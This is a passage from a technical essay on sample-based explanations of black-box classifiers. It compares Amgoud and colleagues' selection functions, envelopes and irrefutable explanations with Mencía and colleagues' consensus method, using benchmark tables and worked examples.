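Amgoud and colleagues tested the functions on data about income (adult), diabetes, lending, survival on the *Titanic*, and recidivism, using shortened versions of the adult and recidivism datasets. In their first experiment, they built the whole feature space for each problem, shuffled it, and generated arguments from different portions of it. They then counted the arguments with no attackers. The results, as percentages of all the arguments, were:

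| Dataset | 25% of the feature space | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.00 | 0.52 | 7.78 | 27.36 | 50.48 | 100 |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 1.01 | 13.18 | 37.60 | 60.36 | 100 |
| Lending | 0.02 | 0.85 | 13.76 | 41.51 | 66.66 | 100 |
| Titanic | 0.00 | 3.48 | 16.39 | 32.63 | 50.74 | 100 |
| Recidivism | 0.00 | 0.04 | 2.84 | 16.03 | 38.96 | 100 |

Even when the sample covered 93.75% of the adult feature space, about half the arguments had an attacker. Real samples usually cover far less. With 30 binary features, 10,000 instances cover less than 0.001% of the feature space.

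The experiment may exaggerate the problem because it treats every combination of values as possible. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that real instances may occupy only a small part of the space, but say this is usually hard to know. If the constraints are known, Cooper and Amgoud's definition of incoherence removes some of the attacks.

In the hiking sample, suppose we knew that everyone has either a vacation or a meeting, but never both. "No vacation" and "meeting" would then have no attackers, so the 2021 function would give an explanation for everyone who does not hike. It would still withhold both reasons for hiking, because "concert but no exhibition" attacks them. Adding x8 would refute that argument and let the function explain everyone, but the sample would then contain all eight possible people.

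The second experiment measured the percentage of instances in each dataset that received an explanation. All four functions used the universal rule:

| Selection function | Adult | Diabetes | Lending | Titanic | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max (the 2021 function) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card-c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card | 40 | 60 | 48 | 43 | 48 |
| Card-i | 14 | 36 | 42 | 81 | 96 |

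Amgoud and colleagues attribute Card-c's failure to the datasets having only two classes. Any set with an argument for each class gets the highest possible score, so Card-c rules out few sets, and those it keeps may have nothing in common.

The other two new functions, Card and Card-i, improve greatly on the 2021 function, but neither is consistently better than the other. Card explains more instances on adult, diabetes and lending, while Card-i explains about twice as many as Card on the other two datasets. On adult, even Card leaves 60% of the instances without an explanation, which would be a serious problem wherever people have a legal right to one. Amgoud and colleagues recommend Mix for healthcare and banking, where people often ask for explanations, but did not include it in the experiments.

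### Coherent explanations can be false

Amgoud and colleagues call coherent explanations "correct" and measure correctness by the percentage of arguments without attackers. Explanations must be coherent for all of them to be true, since two true explanations cannot conflict. But coherent explanations can still be false, as a sample of two rows is enough to show.

Suppose the sample contains only (0,0), in class 0, and (1,0), in class 1. The only arguments are {(f1,0)} for class 0 and {(f1,1)} for class 1. No instance can satisfy both, so neither attacks the other, and the 2021 function returns both. But the classifier may put the unseen instance (0,1) in class 1, which would make {(f1,0)} false as an explanation for class 0. Nothing attacks {(f1,0)} because no sampled instance has f2 = 1, so no argument from the sample can contain (f2,1).

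If arguments did not have to appear in a sampled instance, {(f2,1)} would count as an argument for both classes, since no sampled instance contradicts either claim, and it would attack both explanations. More generally, any unseen instance that fits an explanation would contain an argument for another class, so an explanation would survive only if the sample included every instance that fits it. The surviving explanations would all be true, but only because every instance that fits them had already been checked.

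An argument with attackers can also be true. All five hiking arguments have attackers, so by this measure none is correct. Yet the three arguments for not hiking could all be true together, because all seven rows fit a classifier that predicts hiking only for people who have a vacation and no meeting, and who have an exhibition if they have a concert.

The first experiment measured how often arguments conflict, not how often they are false. Amgoud and colleagues had the classes for the whole feature space, so they could have checked directly whether each argument was true. The second experiment has a similar limit, because a function can explain many instances coherently and still be wrong. In the hiking sample, for example, Card selects three reasons for not hiking because they form the largest set, but two of them are false if vacation alone decides the prediction.

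## Accepting longer explanations so that every instance gets one

No function can guarantee existence, coherence and minimality together, so in 2024 Amgoud and colleagues chose to give up minimality and accept explanations that contain unnecessary literals. They keep existence because lawmakers have begun to ask for explanations on behalf of people affected by AI decisions. The paper cites the European Commission's 2021 proposal for AI regulation and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They keep coherence to avoid errors, since conflicting explanations cannot all be true.

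Their first example suggests another argument, arguably a better one than the legal one. It has four possible instances, two of them in the sample:

| Instance | f1 | f2 | Class | In the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

In the sample, {(f2,0)} is enough to guarantee class 0 for x1, so a function that guarantees minimality must omit (f1,0). But x3, which is outside the sample, also contains (f2,0) and gets class 1. The only true explanation of x1 is the full pair {(f1,0), (f2,0)}. Minimality forbids it because a literal can look unnecessary when the sample lacks the instance in which it matters.

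### Which properties can go together

The 2024 paper has ten axioms. A function satisfies two of them, feasibility and validity, exactly when it returns only weak explanations, which are sets of an instance's literals that guarantee its class in the sample. These sets need not be minimal. The other eight are existence, coherence, monotonicity, the converse of monotonicity, and two versions each of minimality and completeness, one tested on the sample and the other on the whole feature space. Completeness requires a function to return every weak explanation.

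Amgoud and colleagues assume feasibility and validity and ask which other axioms are compatible with them. They find five minimal incompatible sets, which no function can satisfy unless at least one axiom is dropped, and dropping any one is enough. They also find five maximal compatible sets, to which no further axiom can be added. Every combination of axioms either contains one of the incompatible sets or is contained in one of the compatible sets, so no new function can avoid the conflicts.

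Two of the incompatible sets of properties matter most here. No function can satisfy existence, coherence and minimality together. No function can satisfy feasibility, coherence and completeness together either, so one that is feasible and coherent must leave out some weak explanations, possibly including true ones.

Two of the compatible sets contain both existence and coherence, along with monotonicity. One also includes minimality, provided that minimality is judged over the whole feature space. However, the functions that satisfy these sets in the paper use the classifier's predictions for instances outside the sample.

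Counting the axioms a function satisfies is a poor way to choose one. A function that never returns an explanation satisfies seven of the ten, while the two most useful functions in the paper satisfy only four.

### Coherent sets that cover the sample

In the three-row sample behind the impossibility theorem, {(f2,1)} explains class 0 and {(f1,1)} explains class 1, but the unseen instance (1,1) fits both. Lengthening the first explanation to {(f1,0), (f2,1)} removes the conflict, because the two explanations then give f1 different values. Lengthening the second would also work.

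Amgoud and colleagues define an envelope as a coherent set of weak explanations that includes at least one for every sampled instance. An envelope always exists because the sample itself is one. Two different instances disagree on at least one feature, so using complete instances as explanations never creates a conflict.

The main theorem is that a function guarantees feasibility, existence and coherence exactly when it chooses an envelope for each sample and gives each instance the members of the envelope that the instance contains. One direction follows from the definition. For the other, all the explanations that a function with the three properties returns for a sample form an envelope, because existence ensures that they cover every instance and coherence ensures that they don't conflict.

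The proof has a small gap. By the paper's definition, an instance must receive every member of the envelope that the instance contains. But a function could have all three properties and still give a short explanation to one customer while withholding it from another who also fits it. The theorem is correct if functions may withhold some members, as long as every instance gets at least one.

The paper also shows that for every envelope, some classifier agrees with the sample and makes all the envelope's explanations true. This classifier gives each instance that fits an explanation the class which that explanation supports. Coherence ensures that no instance gets two classes, and the remaining instances can get any class. Coherent explanations could therefore all be true together, but whether they are depends on the real classifier. In the three-row example, keeping {(f1,1)} as an explanation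 for class 1 means guessing that (1,1) is in class 1, whereas lengthening both explanations avoids the guess.

### Three ways to choose an envelope

The trivial function uses the sample as its envelope and explains each instance by listing all its literals. It is coherent and monotonic, but Amgoud and colleagues admit that it is useless to anyone who wants to know why the classifier made a decision.

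Even this fallback depends on all inputs having the same features. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) study graphs and strings, where one input can be part of another. If explanations are pieces of text, "great" cannot explain its own positive rating, because "not great" contains it and is negative. They prove that every instance has a sufficient explanation if and only if no instance can be selected as a part of an instance with a different class. Nine of their ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and text did not meet this condition.

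The irrefutable function keeps every weak explanation that doesn't conflict with any weak explanation of another class. This resembles Amgoud's 2021 function, which accepted only arguments without attackers, but the candidates no longer have to be minimal. Since a complete instance never conflicts with a weak explanation of another class, every instance gets at least one explanation.

The surrogate function replaces the black box with a simpler classifier that assigns the same classes to the sampled instances, and explains that classifier over the whole feature space. A decision tree can serve as this classifier, because one can keep adding tests until the tree matches the black box on every sampled instance. The explanations are coherent because the tree assigns each instance only one class.

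On the original hiking sample of seven people, the shortest explanations for two of them are:

| Function | x1, who does not hike | x2, who hikes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No vacation, no concert, a meeting, no exhibition | Vacation, no concert, no meeting, no exhibition |
| Irrefutable | No vacation and a meeting | Vacation, no concert and no meeting |
| Surrogate, with a tree that tests vacation | No vacation | Vacation |
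| Surrogate, with a tree that tests meeting | A meeting | No meeting |

The irrefutable function includes both vacation and meeting in its explanation, so there is no need to guess which one matters. For x2, the explanation must also include "no concert", because it would otherwise conflict with "concert but no exhibition", a weak explanation for not hiking. The 2021 function produced no explanations for this sample, while the irrefutable function produces one with at most three literals for each of the seven people.

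The surrogate explanations are shorter because they rely on assumptions built into the tree. Vacation and meeting separate the classes equally well, so a tree-learning program might choose between them by column order. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* also points out that any algorithm that learns a tree must make assumptions about instances outside the sample.

Amgoud and colleagues prove that both functions can run in polynomial time. To test whether an explanation E is irrefutable, they take each sampled instance of another class and remove the literals that clash with E. If the remaining literals do not guarantee that instance's class in the sample, no subset of them can, so one check per instance is enough. For m instances and n features, the test takes about m²n steps (they give a looser bound of m²n²). Finding a minimal irrefutable explanation by deleting literals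 one at a time takes up to n such tests. With 60 features and 10,000 instances, this could take 360 billion comparisons, 10,000 times as many as for a plausible explanation.

### The price of each choice

Amgoud and colleagues compare the functions on the zoo dataset, which has 101 animals, 16 features and seven classes. They assume the classifier labels all 101 animals correctly. Their irrefutable explanation for classifying an antelope as a mammal has 14 literals: it has hair, a backbone, teeth, a tail and four legs, gives milk, breathes, is about the size of a cat or larger, has no feathers, lays no eggs, and is not airborne, aquatic, predatory or venomous. Removing any one of these would create a conflict. The explanation is little more than a description of an antelope, since it leaves out only whether the animal has fins or is domestic.

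For the surrogate function, they used ID3, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees. Its tree tests milk first, because milk separates the mammals from all the other animals. So the explanation for the antelope is just "gives milk", and the explanation for a crow being a bird is "has feathers and does not give milk".

These explanations are easy to read, but they depend on which tree the algorithm happened to build. A tree that tests feathers first could fit all 101 animals equally well, and it would explain the crow by "has feathers" and the antelope by "gives milk and has no feathers". The two trees assign different classes to an animal that has feathers and gives milk, and none of the 101 animals has both features. A user who sees only "gives milk" cannot tell that the black box may also use feathers.

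Accepting longer explanations does not guarantee correct ones either. In the four-instance example at the start of this section, the irrefutable function returns {(f2,0)} as an explanation of x1, even though the unseen x3 is a counterexample. The sampled instances x1 and x2 differ only in f2, so every weak explanation of x2 must contain (f2,1) and therefore cannot conflict with {(f2,0)}. An explanation is irrefutable only in the sense that no other explanation from the same sample conflicts with it, so a new instance can still refute it.

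Like Amgoud's 2021 function, the irrefutable function can gain or lose explanations when a new instance removes or creates a conflict. But every instance still has at least one, because its complete list of literals always remains an explanation.

### Explanations that no larger sample can refute

Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, build explanations without guessing. They start from complete instances, which are always true explanations of their own classes, and shorten them with consensus, an operation from propositional logic. If a class has one explanation for each possible value of a feature, they drop that feature and combine the remaining literals. If those literals are consistent, the result is also a true explanation, because the feature must take one of its values and each value leads to the same class.

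In the hiking sample, x1 and x3 differ only in whether there is an exhibition, and neither person hikes. Consensus therefore gives "no vacation, no concert and a meeting". In the same way, x5 and x6 give "no vacation, a concert and a meeting". These two explanations differ only in the concert, so a second round gives "no vacation and a meeting". This explanation is certain to be true, because the sample contains all four people who fit it.

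In general, consensus produces exactly the explanations for which every possible matching instance is in the sample and has the right class. Mencía and colleagues use this to prove that the explanations are coherent and monotonic. They also prove that, when only the sample is available, no other explanations are certain to remain valid as the sample grows. A missing matching instance might turn out to have a different class and refute the explanation. For the same reason, the explanations consensus produces are the only ones guaranteed to be true for every classifier that agrees with the sample.

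Consensus explanations are only some of the irrefutable ones. In the hiking sample, the shortest explanations of the two kinds happen to be the same. In the four-instance example, {(f2,0)} is not a consensus explanation because x3 is missing. The 14-literal explanation of the antelope would not be one either, because it also applies to otherwise identical animals with fins, and the zoo has none.

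Because so few explanations pass this test, finding them all is easy. For each explanation of x, some sampled instance of the same class agrees with x on exactly the features in the explanation. The program can therefore compare x with each sampled instance of its class, list the features they share, and count the matching instances to check that all are present. An instance has no more consensus explanations than the sample has rows, and finding them all takes O(m²n) steps. The same procedure finds the shortest one, a problem that is NP-hard for plausible explanations.

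What Mencía and colleagues give up is brevity. They tested the method on the zoo data without duplicate rows, on a dataset of chess positions, and on a dataset of cars that contains every possible instance:

| | Zoo | Chess | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Average number of explanations per instance | 3.03 | 11.86 | 24.12 |
| Average length of an instance's shortest explanation | 14.98 | 33.68 | 2.10 |
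| Shortest explanation in the dataset | 14 | 31 | 1 |
| Average seconds per instance | 0.0005 | 2.13 | 0.22 |

For 16 of the 59 animals, the only explanation was the complete list of features. The method can give short explanations when no data is missing, as it did for cars, but the data for a black box is rarely complete.

The explanations are so long because leaving out k yes-or-no features requires 2^k sampled instances, all in the same class. With a sample of 10,000 instances, an explanation can leave out at most 13 features, so if there are 60, every explanation has at least 47 literals. Leaving out half of the 60 would require more than a billion instances.

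In another experiment, Mencía and colleagues gradually enlarged samples from three complete datasets. The shortest explanations shrank fairly steadily in two datasets of 64 instances each, but in the car data they shrank mostly near the end. They suggest that the car dataset's larger size may explain this. The number of values per feature probably matters too. An explanation can leave out two features with four values each only if the sample contains all 16 instances that this requires. If the sample is a random half of the car data and includes the instance to be explained, the chance that it also includes the other 15 is about 1 in 35,000. With 95% of the data, the chance is about 46%.

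At the same conference, Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues presented CovAXp, which favors short explanations instead. Joao Marques-Silva co-wrote both papers, and the two methods can work together. Mencía and colleagues propose using their method to check shorter explanations, in particular by finding necessary features, which are the features that appear in every true abductive explanation of a decision.

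A feature is necessary if and only if changing it alone can change the class. A fixed sample contained an instance proving that at least one feature was necessary for 7% of the animals, 32% of the chess positions and 76% of the cars. Someone who can query the black box doesn't need the sample to contain such an instance, because they can test each yes-or-no feature with one query. With 60 such features, 60 queries are enough to find every literal that a true explanation of the decision must contain.

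In the hiking example, this could partly settle the question the sample leaves open. Suppose we run the classifier on someone identical to x1, who has a meeting and no vacation, except that this person has a vacation. If the prediction changes to hiking, every true explanation of x1 must include "no vacation", so "a meeting" alone is a false explanation.
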